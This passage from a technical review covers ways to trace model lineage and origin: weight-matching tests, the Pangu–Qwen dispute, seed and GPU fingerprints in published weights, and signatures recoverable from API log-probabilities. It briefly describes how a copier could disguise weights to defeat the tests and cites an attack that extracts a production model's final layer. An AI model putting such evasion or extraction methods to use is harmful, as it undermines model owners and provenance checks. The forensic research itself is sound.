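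With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which is far too high for searching a large library. A p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 shuffles, each followed by a comparison of billions of weights. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by using a statistic whose distribution for independent models is known in advance.

For a given layer, one test computes the cosine between the incoming weights of every hidden unit in one model and those of every hidden unit in the other. An assignment algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine. For independent models, the permutation symmetry of hidden units makes this matching a random permutation. For a descendant, each unit tends to match the unit in the same position, because further training changes the units' weights without reordering the units.

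Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the matching follows the original order. If dᵢ is the difference between the position of unit i and the position of its match, and h is the number of units, then

r = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

A perfect match gives r = 1, and a random matching gives r near 0. The p-value is the probability that a value drawn from Student's t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds t = r √((h − 2)/(1 − r²)). This distribution is an approximation, but a very good one for thousands of units.

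Even a weak correlation is strong evidence of descent because layers are so wide. LLaMA-7B has 11,008 hidden units per layer, so r = 0.1 gives t ≈ 10.5 and a p-value below 10⁻²⁴. The result would still be significant even if most units matched the wrong partner.

Fisher's method combines the p-values p₁ to p_L from L layers by computing −2 Σ ln pₗ and comparing the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. The p-values must be independent under the null hypothesis, and they are, because one can shuffle the hidden units of each layer separately.

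### Results on public models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the LLaMA-7B architecture. The models form six families, each descended from a different model trained from scratch. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related and 141 are not. The researchers ran the shuffle test on the distance between the models' weights, and ran the matching test both on weights and on activations. All three tests found all 69 related pairs. These are some of the p-values for Llama-2-7B:

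| Compared with Llama-2-7B | Related? | 99 shuffles | Matched weights | Matched activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | No | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | No | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | about 0 | about 0 |
| CodeLlama | Yes | 0.01 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Llemma | Yes | 0.01 | about 0 | about 0 |

"About 0" means at or below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest positive number that standard 64-bit arithmetic can store at full precision. A model's name doesn't reliably indicate its ancestry. For example, Vicuna 1.1 descends from the first LLaMA, but Vicuna 1.5 descends from Llama 2.

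Llemma is the hardest case in the table because its developers trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens to make it, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. Its weights have a cosine of only 0.51 with Llama 2's, but the matching test shows that its hidden units are still in their original positions, to a degree that chance can't explain.

The tests also compared Llama 2-70B with Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, and gave a p-value of about 0. The same comparison gave p-values of 0.57 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.54 for Palmyra-Fin-70B, which have the same architecture. The tests show only that Miqu and Llama 2 are not independent. They would give the same result if Llama 2 came from Miqu, or if both came from a third model, so the conclusion that Miqu descends from Llama 2 also depends on what people know about the models' histories.

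A measure that looks useless can work once its score is turned into a p-value. Earlier researchers had rejected the plain distance between weights because some related pairs of models were further apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues used the same distance in the shuffle test and could tell every related pair from the unrelated ones. They suggest that the shuffles put the distances on a common scale, since a model with large weights is far from almost every other model and so are its shuffled copies.

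Shuffling the hidden units can't calibrate a comparison of outputs, because it leaves the outputs unchanged and every copy gets the same score. Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' next-token probabilities, and CodeLlama differed more from its ancestor Llama-2-7B than the unrelated LLaMA-7B did.

### Testing a disguised copy

A second test by Zhu and colleagues is designed for copies whose hidden units someone has reordered. It relies on the fact that each hidden unit in a Llama-type model has two parts. For a token's vector x, the feed-forward step computes

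(σ(xG) ⊙ xU) D

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit thus has a "gate" value from G and an "up" value from U, and the model multiplies them. A copier who reorders the gate values has to reorder the up values in the same way, or the model would multiply the wrong pairs.

The verifier runs both models on the same text and records the gate and up values in each layer. It matches the two models' units by their gate values and, separately, by their up values. The test computes the Spearman correlation between the two matchings. If the copier has moved unit 5 to position 900, both matchings pair 5 with 900 and still agree. Rotating the token vectors, which defeats AWM's alignment, doesn't help the copier either, because the change to G and U that keeps the model working also keeps the gate and up values, xG and xU, the same.

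Because of this robustness, the test no longer gives exact p-values. Shuffling the first model's units changes both matchings in the same way and doesn't affect their agreement, so shuffled copies can't be used to estimate how much agreement to expect by chance. The matchings might also agree more often than chance would suggest even when the models are unrelated, because if both models happened to learn a similar hidden unit, its gate and up values could each lead to the same match.

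The values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as proper p-values would be. This supports reading a result of 0.05 as a false-match rate of about 5%. But 141 pairs are too few to confirm that a result of 10⁻³⁰ would occur that rarely by chance.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether two models trained with the same recipe on the same data would match. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the OLMo architecture, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The second test gave 0.81 after 100 million tokens, 0.44 after 1 billion, 0.34 after 10 billion and 0.03 after 18 billion. They don't count this as a false match, which is fair compared with the values near zero that real descendants give. But the steady fall is a reason to repeat the experiment with longer training. The tests with exact p-values showed no such trend.

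To simulate a determined copier, they took Vicuna 1.5 and replaced one feed-forward layer at a time with a new one, twice as wide and with random weights. They trained each replacement to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random inputs, then compared it with the corresponding layer of Llama-2-7B. Of the 32 replacements, 31 gave values of 10⁻¹⁷⁴ or lower. The exception was the replacement for layer 31, which reproduced the original layer's outputs poorly but still gave about 10⁻²⁶.

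This robustness also shows that the test can match layers that share no inherited weights. Each new layer began from random weights and learned only from the old layer's outputs, yet it developed recognisably similar hidden units. A near-zero value for a single layer can therefore mean that someone either copied its weights or trained it to imitate the original layer closely.

The same effect lets the test compare models that have no gate and up values, such as GPT-2, which has an ordinary feed-forward step. The verifier trains a gated layer to imitate the original layer in each model, then compares the two gated layers. GPT-2 and a fine-tuned descendant scored 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, while GPT-2 and the separately trained first GPT scored 0.36.

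A copier can break the published version's up matching, though not its gate matching, by reversing the sign of every up value and of every value in D, which leaves the outputs unchanged. The method pairs units with high cosines, but each unit's up values now have a cosine of about −1 with those of its true counterpart. Using the absolute value of the cosine would fix this.

### Finding the copied layers

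The second test works on one layer at a time, so it can show which parts of a model came from another. The verifier compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other and looks for very low values.

Meta has said it made two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, by pruning Llama-3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 3B model's 28 layers with each of the 8B model's 32 layers and accepted a pair as a match if its value was below 0.0001. That makes 896 comparisons, so if the values behave like p-values, chance should produce fewer than one false match. The accepted matches show which of the larger model's layers Meta probably kept.

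The matching also shows which hidden units Meta kept. Each layer of the 8B model has 14,336 hidden units, and each layer of the 3B model has 8,192. In the first layer, the units Meta kept came from all over the original layer, not just from the first 8,192.

Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, reconstructed the pruning of the 1B model with a different method, which compares weights. The model's 16 layers correspond to layers 0 to 5, every third layer from 8 to 29, and layers 30 and 31 of the 8B model, with layers numbered from zero. REEF gave high similarities to many pairs of layers in the same two models and couldn't show which layer came from which.

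Some models inherit only certain matrices. StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines parts of Mistral-7B with components of a different design. Zhu and colleagues applied the weight-matching test to individual matrices in StripedHyena's first block. The p-values were about 10⁻¹⁸⁹ for the query matrix and about 10⁻¹⁶ for the embedding table, but 0.52 and 0.72 for the gate and up matrices. A single similarity score averaged over the whole model would have hidden these differences.

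### The Pangu Pro MoE dispute

In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which has several parallel feed-forward networks in each layer and uses only some of them for each token. According to *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), Huawei "upcycled" the smaller Qwen model into this larger form, continued training it, and presented the result as its own work.

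Their evidence was a simple fingerprint. For each layer, they computed the standard deviation of the entries in each of the attention step's query, key, value and output matrices. This gives four curves per model that show how the spread of the weights changes from the first layer to the last. They rescaled each curve to have mean 0 and variance 1, then computed the correlation between the two models' curves. If the models had different numbers of layers, they stretched the shorter curve by interpolation.

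The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs, an average of 0.927. Their feed-forward curves also looked alike.

Any two such curves that rise fairly steadily will correlate strongly, because rescaling removes their level and spread and leaves only their shape. Suppose the standard deviations of the weights in one five-layer model are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 (in some small unit) and those in another are 10, 12, 13, 16 and 18. Their correlation is 0.99, although the second model's weights are several times larger. How strongly a high correlation supports descent therefore depends on how often unrelated models have curves of similar shape.

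Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models, which makes 66 pairs. Most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, and the researchers called the Pangu–Qwen correlation of 0.927 a clear outlier. But correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so the highest came close to the Pangu–Qwen result. The researchers described this range as the natural variation to expect even among models that share training methods. The sample is also too small to establish a low false-match rate. Even if the other 65 pairs were independent and none scored as high, the true rate could be about 4%.

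The tests also included known descendants. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B had almost the same curves as the Llama model it came from, and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B stayed similar to the smaller Qwen model that Alibaba had upcycled to make it. These cases show that the fingerprint can survive the kind of conversion that Huawei allegedly carried out, but not that only descendants score highly, which the accusation depended on.

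Yoon and colleagues then claimed that such a resemblance was extremely unlikely to arise independently, but they did not calculate the probability. The usual p-value for a correlation would not provide it, because that p-value is calculated as if the layers were independent observations, and neighbouring layers in a smooth curve have similar values.

The shuffle test can't calibrate this fingerprint either. Reordering hidden units only rearranges the entries of a matrix, which leaves their standard deviation unchanged, so every shuffled copy would have the same score. Shuffling whole layers would change the score, but layers are not interchangeable in the way hidden units are, since early and late layers have different functions. Calibrating the fingerprint requires comparing many unrelated models.

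Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops the Pangu models, denied that it had built Pangu Pro MoE by further training another company's model.

Later work partly supports the doubts about the fingerprint. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested it on more than 110 pairs of models in *Who Built This Model?* Pairs built on the same base model scored high, but the scores of independently developed pairs overlapped substantially with those of pairs from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which differ in size. Chen and colleagues rescaled their scores to run from 0 to 1, so their results don't show what share of unrelated pairs would exceed a correlation of 0.927, and that share remains unpublished.

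Chen and colleagues' own alternative also suggests that a shared recipe can produce similar curves. For each matrix, they take the square root of the sum of the squared entries. When the entries average about zero, this is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant that depends on the matrix's size, and that constant doesn't affect the correlation if it is the same in every layer. They apply the measure to the feed-forward matrices as well as the attention matrices, and use it to recognise models from the same series even when the models differ in size. A measure that does this well can't by itself distinguish copied weights from similar training.

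Zhang provides much stronger evidence that Huawei reused Qwen's weights. The method compares the embeddings of the 101,486 tokens that the two models' vocabularies share. It finds the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's. If one model is a copy with its dimensions reordered, this rotation should be close to a permutation, which pairs each dimension of the original with one dimension of the copy. The method then finds the closest permutation and adds up the rotation matrix's entries for the paired dimensions. For n dimensions, a perfect match gives a total of n.

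For unrelated models, Zhang assumes that the rotation is completely random and estimates the chance that any permutation reaches a total of c:

p ≈ n! · exp(−c²/2)

The factor n! accounts for choosing the best of all n! permutations. Both models use 5,120 dimensions, so the estimate is 1 or more, and therefore useless, for totals up to about 280. It falls rapidly after that. The total for Pangu and Qwen was 3,862, which gives a p-value below 10^(−3,000,000). The attention matrices and the shared feed-forward networks also matched.

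The exact p-value is unreliable because, as Zhang warns, rounding errors could make the true value much larger, though still highly significant. The assumption of a random rotation is also stronger than the symmetry that the shuffle test relies on. Adam treats each dimension separately, so training with it preserves symmetry under reordering but not under every rotation. Still, a total of 3,862 is so far above 280 that neither problem plausibly explains the match. The method found no significant match between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, or between small models that Zhang trained on the same data from different random weights.

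This evidence is hard to reconcile with Huawei's denial. The accusation of reuse was probably correct, even though the correlation of 0.927 was not enough to prove it. Like the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the embedding comparison can't show which model came first. Zhang relied on the release dates to determine the order. Pangu Pro MoE appeared about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B.

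## Traces of the random starting point

Zhu and colleagues assume that unrelated models start from independent random weights, but their tests don't require knowing those weights. The starting weights can sometimes be found because they aren't truly random. A pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output only looks random, computes them from a single number, the seed. In PyTorch, widely used software for training networks, one command sets the seed for every device. The same seed gives the same starting weights as long as the software and chip stay the same.

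The starting weights have to differ, because hidden units with identical weights would receive identical updates and never learn different things. Developers commonly draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.02.

Training then adds many small changes. Most training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If w⁰ is a weight's starting value, its final value is

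w = a·w⁰ + Δ

where a is the fraction that weight decay leaves and Δ is everything training added. Suppose a is 0.05, and the values of Δ are as widely spread as the starting values and unrelated to them. The correlation between final and starting weights is then about 0.05. In a single weight this is undetectable. But the correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers has a standard deviation of only about 1/√n, or 0.0003 for 10 million weights. A correlation of 0.05 is therefore about 158 standard deviations (158 "sigma") from zero.

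Some weights keep their random starting pattern almost exactly. A vocabulary often includes tokens that never occur in the training text. If the model keeps its embeddings separate from its output layer, gradients never update the embeddings of those tokens, and weight decay only shrinks them all by the same factor.

### What an untrained model outputs

The starting weights also affect a model's outputs. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, gave an untrained LLaMA-style model 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded the most probable next token for each. About 20% of the tokens accounted for 80% of these predictions, whereas an unbiased model's predictions would be spread evenly over the vocabulary. A different seed produced a different set of frequently predicted tokens.

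Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found a much stronger bias in an untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters. With random seed 42, token 23,062 was the top prediction for 6.35% of the sequences, and with seed 43, token 20,694 was the top prediction for 10.2%. An even spread over a vocabulary of about 50,000 would give each token 0.002%.

The nonlinear function in the feed-forward step pushes every input in the same direction. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a hidden unit's output is never negative and its average over random inputs is positive. Multiplying these averages by the next weight matrix gives the direction of the push, a fixed vector that depends on the random weights and not on the input.

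The size of the push is easy to calculate. If the values entering ReLU are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the outputs have mean s/√(2π) and mean square s²/2. For two unrelated inputs, the expected cosine between the output vectors is the squared mean divided by the mean square:

(s²/2π) / (s²/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

Without the nonlinearity, the cosine would be about 0. Attention in an untrained model roughly averages the vectors of all T tokens, which cancels their differences and keeps the part they share. This raises the cosine to T/(T + π − 1), or 0.98 for 128 tokens. The tokens whose output weights point in the shared direction then get the highest scores.

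In small LLaMA-style models the bias is far weaker. The most frequent token came up for only 0.06% to 0.09% of the sequences, and it changed with sequence length even when the seed stayed the same. A list of a model's most frequent tokens would therefore be a poor identifier, even before training.

### The SeedPrints test

SeedPrints compares a finer pattern, namely how a model's outputs vary from one random input to another. It requires white-box access, because the verifier feeds random vectors into the model in place of token embeddings. The test has four steps:

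1. Run both models on the same random inputs and record either the scores for every token or the last layer's hidden vector.
2. In each model, find the output dimensions with the lowest average, and keep those that appear on both lists.
3. For each dimension kept, measure how similarly the two models rank the inputs.
4. Check whether these correlations are higher than the ones that two tables of random numbers would give.

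Step 3 uses Kendall's tau, which is the number of input pairs the two models put in the same order, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if one model's values for four inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other's are 2, 1, 3 and 4, the models agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

Tong and colleagues found that the average rank correlation (tau) between a trained model and its starting point settles at only about 0.006. With 10,000 inputs, tau has a standard deviation of 0.0067 by chance, so a value of 0.006 in one dimension can't be distinguished from chance. Averaging over 50 independent dimensions would cut the standard deviation to 0.0009, putting 0.006 more than six standard deviations from zero.

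Tong and colleagues trained small 12-layer models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens of web text, with the same data in the same order. These are the p-values for the LLaMA-style models, using hidden vectors and a t-test:

| Comparison | p-values |
|---|---|
| Untrained models with different seeds | 0.36, 0.68, 0.36, 0.43 |
| Untrained model and the model trained from it | 2 × 10⁻⁸, 7 × 10⁻⁶, 6 × 10⁻⁴, 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
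| Untrained model and a model trained from another seed | 0.39, 0.035, 0.43, 0.39 |

At the chosen threshold of 0.01, every verdict is right. Versions saved during training also matched their later descendants.

The p-values are probably less exact than those of the shuffle test. Counting the Qwen-style models, three of the eight comparisons of the kind in the last row gave values between 0.026 and 0.036, although only about one in twenty should fall below 0.05. A likely reason is that a real model's dimensions vary together, unlike the columns in a table of random numbers, so they contain less evidence than the t-test assumes. Li and colleagues also describe a revised test that uses the highest-scoring dimensions instead of the lowest, yet their hidden-vector p-values for these models are identical to those in the earlier paper, so one of the descriptions probably doesn't match the calculation.

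The signal also fades with long training. Tong and colleagues tested descendants of Llama-2-7B and got p-values of 10⁻⁹⁶ for Vicuna 1.5 (fine-tuned on 370 million tokens), 0.0005 for Meditron (48 billion tokens) and 0.002 for Code Llama (500 billion tokens). A threshold loose enough to detect Code Llama would produce about 4,000 false matches in a library of 2 million models. Zhu and colleagues' matching test gave a p-value of about 0 for Llama-2-7B and Code Llama.

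### Whether a fingerprint should exist from the start

*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) argues that most so-called model fingerprints should not be called fingerprints. In *Finger Prints* (1892), Francis Galton described the ridges on human fingertips as unique to each person and permanent. By analogy, a model's fingerprint should exist before training and always remain detectable. Properties that appear only during training may reflect the data or the training recipe, which unrelated models can share. Tong and colleagues add that researchers mostly test fingerprints on fine-tuned models, where detection is easier, and that this may give "a false sense of safety".

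One supporting experiment started with a LLaMA-style model trained on web text and continued its training on computer code. SeedPrints still matched the result to its parent, with a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁸, while HuRef's products gave a similarity of only 0.12. But in the Qwen-style version, HuRef gave 0.98 for the true descendant and 0.04 for an unrelated model, so HuRef doesn't fail in every case.

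The older methods may also have worked better at the start of training than the reported results indicate. The plain cosine similarity between each untrained LLaMA-style model and its trained version was 0.58. Tong and colleagues count this as a miss because they required 0.8, but the unrelated models in the code experiment scored 0.30. A threshold set from unrelated pairs might have separated the related models from the unrelated ones. The comparison also leaves out the tests by Zhu and colleagues, which are designed to detect a shared starting point.

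The Galton analogy likens a model's starting weights to the fingerprint that identifies a person. It has a more basic problem as a standard for ownership, because the starting weights contain nothing the developer worked for. Tong and colleagues note that seeds have no clear copyright status. An owner wants to protect what the model learned, and a shared starting point doesn't show that anyone copied that learning.

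The seed has lasting effects on behaviour. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, could tell models apart by the models' output text even when only the seed differed. But neither they nor Tong and colleagues recovered the seed.

### Why the chip changes the starting weights

In November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, reported recovering seeds and a trace of the hardware from published weights. It concluded in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that four Chinese companies had used chips that need a US licence for export to China.

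The hardware leaves a trace because a graphics chip (GPU) fills a large matrix in parallel. PyTorch's generator on these chips, Philox, gives each parallel worker, or thread, its own sequence of random numbers. The seed and the thread's number determine that sequence. With T threads, thread 0 fills positions 0, T, 2T and so on, thread 1 fills the positions just after those, and the value at position i is

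w⁰ᵢ = g(seed, i mod T, ⌊i/T⌋)

Here i mod T is the thread's number, and ⌊i/T⌋ is how many values that thread has already written. Suppose thread A's sequence is A1, A2, A3, thread B's is B1, B2, B3, and so on. Changing the number of threads moves the values around:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
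| 4 threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

Only the first three positions agree. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) reports that for a large matrix, PyTorch actually uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors.

| Nvidia chips | Processor cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper: H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
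| Blackwell: B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell: GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Given the same seed, a Hopper chip and a Blackwell chip generate the same first 270,336 values of a matrix, but almost none of the values after that match. Those first values make up less than 3% of a matrix of 10 million weights.

PyTorch users had run into this effect before. In a forum thread, *Randn output differs locally vs Google Colab instance with same seed*, one user's laptop and a Google server generated different values for a list of 10,241 random numbers. Another user got the server's values on a GTX 1050 Ti but couldn't explain the difference. The laptop's chip, a GTX 950M, has five processor cores with 2,048 threads each, for a total of 10,240, one fewer than the list needed. The GTX 1050 Ti has six cores, which give it enough threads for the whole list.

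### Searching for the seed

Unemployment Labs tried many seeds and thread counts. For each combination, one can regenerate the starting weights and measure their correlation with the published weights. The correlation should be near zero if either the seed or the thread count is wrong, so the right combination should stand out.

A search this large will also turn up some impressive coincidences. It covered about 6 trillion combinations, and Unemployment Labs expected the best chance match to reach about 8 sigma. That figure is easy to check. The probability that a normally distributed score exceeds z standard deviations is roughly e^(−z²/2). Among N scores, the highest should therefore lie near the z at which N·e^(−z²/2) = 1, which gives

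z = √(2 ln N) = √(2 × 29.4) ≈ 7.7

for N = 6 × 10¹². A match of 7 sigma, overwhelming in a single test, would mean nothing here. But the strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test reported was 20 sigma. If wrong combinations give normally distributed scores, the probability of even one 20-sigma match in the whole search is below 10⁻⁷⁵.

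According to Owen, Unemployment Labs also tested each winning combination on weights it had kept out of the search. This is a good safeguard, because a combination that won by luck would have no advantage on new weights.

None of this rules out a systematic mistake, such as a wrong assumption about how the software assigns threads. The best check is to compare the results with hardware that developers have disclosed, but disclosure is limited. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no public information about training chips for more than 40% of the 4,000 most downloaded models. Unemployment Labs got all 24 of the models it could compare right, though a method that was wrong 12% of the time would still do this about once in twenty tries. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra is a useful case because its technical report lists the GB200 for one phase of training,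 and the weights matched 152 cores. Unemployment Labs also reproduced the matches for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 on physical Blackwell chips.

The results show each company moving from one generation of chips to the next:

| Company | Latest listed model matching Hopper | Models matching Blackwell (cores) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash (148) and V4-Pro (152), April 2026 |
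| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | K3 (152), July 2026; K3.1-Pro (152), November 2026 |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3 (148), June 2026 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash (152), October 2026 |

The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Nvidia's Hopper chips. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on another kind of chip, and Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia pattern in its weights.

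The search can succeed only if it tries the right seed. PyTorch accepts about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different 64-bit seeds, and 6 trillion combinations cover fewer than one in 3 million of them. The method presumably works because developers choose small, memorable numbers such as 42. There may be a faster method. *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2025) reports practical attacks that need few resources against the Philox random number generator, though nobody would normally have the generator's exact output after training.

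### What a shared seed shows about lineage

Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro have the same seed and core count. Unemployment Labs suggests that K3.1-Pro may be K3 with further post-training, the training that follows the main run. That is the natural reading, but the seed alone doesn't prove it. Moonshot could have trained a second model from scratch with the same settings, and its matching matrices would have started from the same values. Even two unrelated laboratories could start from the same values by accident if they used the same default seed, software and chips, and matrices of the same shape.

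Zhu and colleagues' tests couldn't distinguish a fine-tuned copy from a model trained separately from the same seed, because two runs from one seed already violate their null hypothesis of independence. The distance between the finished models would be more informative. Fine-tuned descendants of LLaMA-7B had cosine similarities above 99% with their parent, and a separate full training run would normally end up much further away. If the seed were known, a verifier could also subtract the starting weights from both models and compare only what training added.

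One model can also contain parts with different origins. Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, is built on the Hopper-era weights but has a small part that matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot probably added that part later, on newer hardware.

### From starting weights to export law

The pattern shows how the starting weights were created, which takes a tiny fraction of the time that training does. A company could in principle create them on one machine and train on another, so Tom's Hardware overstates the evidence in *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained…* when it calls it strong evidence that the companies trained their models on Blackwell chips. Training on Blackwell is still the most likely explanation, because training software normally creates the weights at the beginning of the same job.

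AMD's MI300X, which the US also restricts, gives the same patterns if someone configures it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units, so the patterns alone don't rule out an AMD chip. Nvidia and AMD chips round one calculation slightly differently, and Owen reports that this difference showed that DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting weights came from Nvidia chips. Of 377 values on which the two manufacturers' chips disagree, the published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 and AMD's in none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for them because a company would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way.

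Estimates of how many chips the companies used are much less certain. Unemployment Labs divided the computation each model needed by the speed of a Blackwell chip, assuming 35% utilisation and a training run of about two to three months. This gives 2,000 to 3,000 chips for Kimi K3, with a possible range of 1,000 to 8,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek has disclosed using 2,048. But the calculation assumes that the chips that created the starting weights also did the training, so it isn't evidence that they did.

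A White House official had already accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). The US government says Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

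We can't tell those two routes apart by examining the weights, because a GB200 in Malaysia and one in Beijing produce the same numbers from the same seed. Whether anyone broke export law depends on where the chips were, who owned them and how Moonshot got access. Evidence of this has to come from shipping records, contracts or witnesses.

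## Identifiers read from a model's outputs

A customer of a commercial service can't read the weights, which rules out every comparison described so far. Most services return only text, but some also return the probabilities of possible next tokens.

### The subspace of possible outputs

The probabilities reveal a good deal about a model's last layer, which computes Softmax(Wh + b) from the hidden vector h. If the vocabulary has v tokens and h has d numbers, where d is the model's width, then W has v rows and d columns. Leaving out the constant b, which shifts every output equally, the scores that enter the softmax, called logits, are

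ℓ = Wh

Each logit vector ℓ is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so it lies in the subspace those columns span, whatever the earlier layers compute. Llama 3 8B has about 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its logit vectors lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions within a space of about 128,000.

Services report log-probabilities rather than logits, but centring both lists, by subtracting each list's average, makes them identical. Since log pᵢ = ℓᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ), every log-probability differs from its logit ℓᵢ by the same amount, which centring removes.

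If a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of one, and W is the column (1, 2, −3), every centred output is a multiple of (1, 2, −3). The model could produce (0.5, 1, −1.5) but not (1, 0.5, −1.5).

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the subspace as a signature. A verifier collects d independent outputs, which span the subspace, and checks how closely a combination of them can reproduce a new output. In one test, an output from a version of the small open model Pythia-70M saved during training fitted that version's subspace but not those of the versions saved just before and after it.

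The same measurements reveal the width d, because the number of independent outputs stops growing at d. With nearly 6,000 outputs from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, the number stopped growing between 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would raise the count. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that recovers the matrix W as well as the width.

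Services usually list only the few most probable tokens, but some let customers add a bias β to the logits of chosen tokens. A large bias pushes those tokens into the list, next to the token t that would normally come first. If p′ denotes the biased probabilities, the original ones follow from

log pᵢ = log p′ᵢ − β − log p′ₜ + log pₜ

If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and each request returns a list of five, four of the probabilities are new each time, so one complete output takes 25,000 requests. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering the whole subspace of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $512.

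The subspace identifies only the final layer. Changing a hidden prompt or fine-tuning only the earlier layers changes the outputs but keeps them in the same subspace, while fine-tuning the final layer moves them out of it. An exact match can confirm that a service still uses the same final layer, but someone who copies the model can avoid a match by fine-tuning that layer slightly. A match is also easy to fake, because anyone who has collected d outputs can move another model's outputs into the subspace.

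### Why normalisation leaves an ellipse

Almost every current language model normalises the hidden vector just before the final layer. In simplified form, this divides the vector x by its length to give x̂, which always has length 1 and so lies on a sphere. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ, may add a learned constant β (unrelated to the bias above), and applies W:

ℓ = W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β)

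These steps stretch, rotate and shift the sphere, which turns it into an ellipse, or strictly speaking an ellipsoid in d dimensions.

A verifier tests an output against a known ellipse by undoing the steps that produced it, in reverse order. For example, with two dimensions, scales of 3 and 1, and no shift, the point (2.4, 0.6) becomes (0.8, 0.6) after division by the scales. Its length is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, so the point is on the ellipse. The point (2.4, 0.8) becomes (0.8, 0.8), which has length 1.13, so it is off the ellipse and came from another source. For a real model, the verifier centres the log-probabilities, inverts the effect of W, subtracts β, divides by γ, and checks how far the length is from 1.

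Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2026), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, tried this on Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They first moved each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces, so that the outputs could be told apart only by the ellipse. The true source always had the smallest distance, by several orders of magnitude, even when the alternative was the previous saved version of Olmo 2.

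The test needs only one set of next-token probabilities and the parameters W, γ and β. The verifier doesn't need the prompt or the other layers, and as with the subspace, a match gives no information about those layers. Quantization usually doesn't change the final layer, so a compressed copy's outputs should stay on the ellipse.

### What it costs to copy the ellipse

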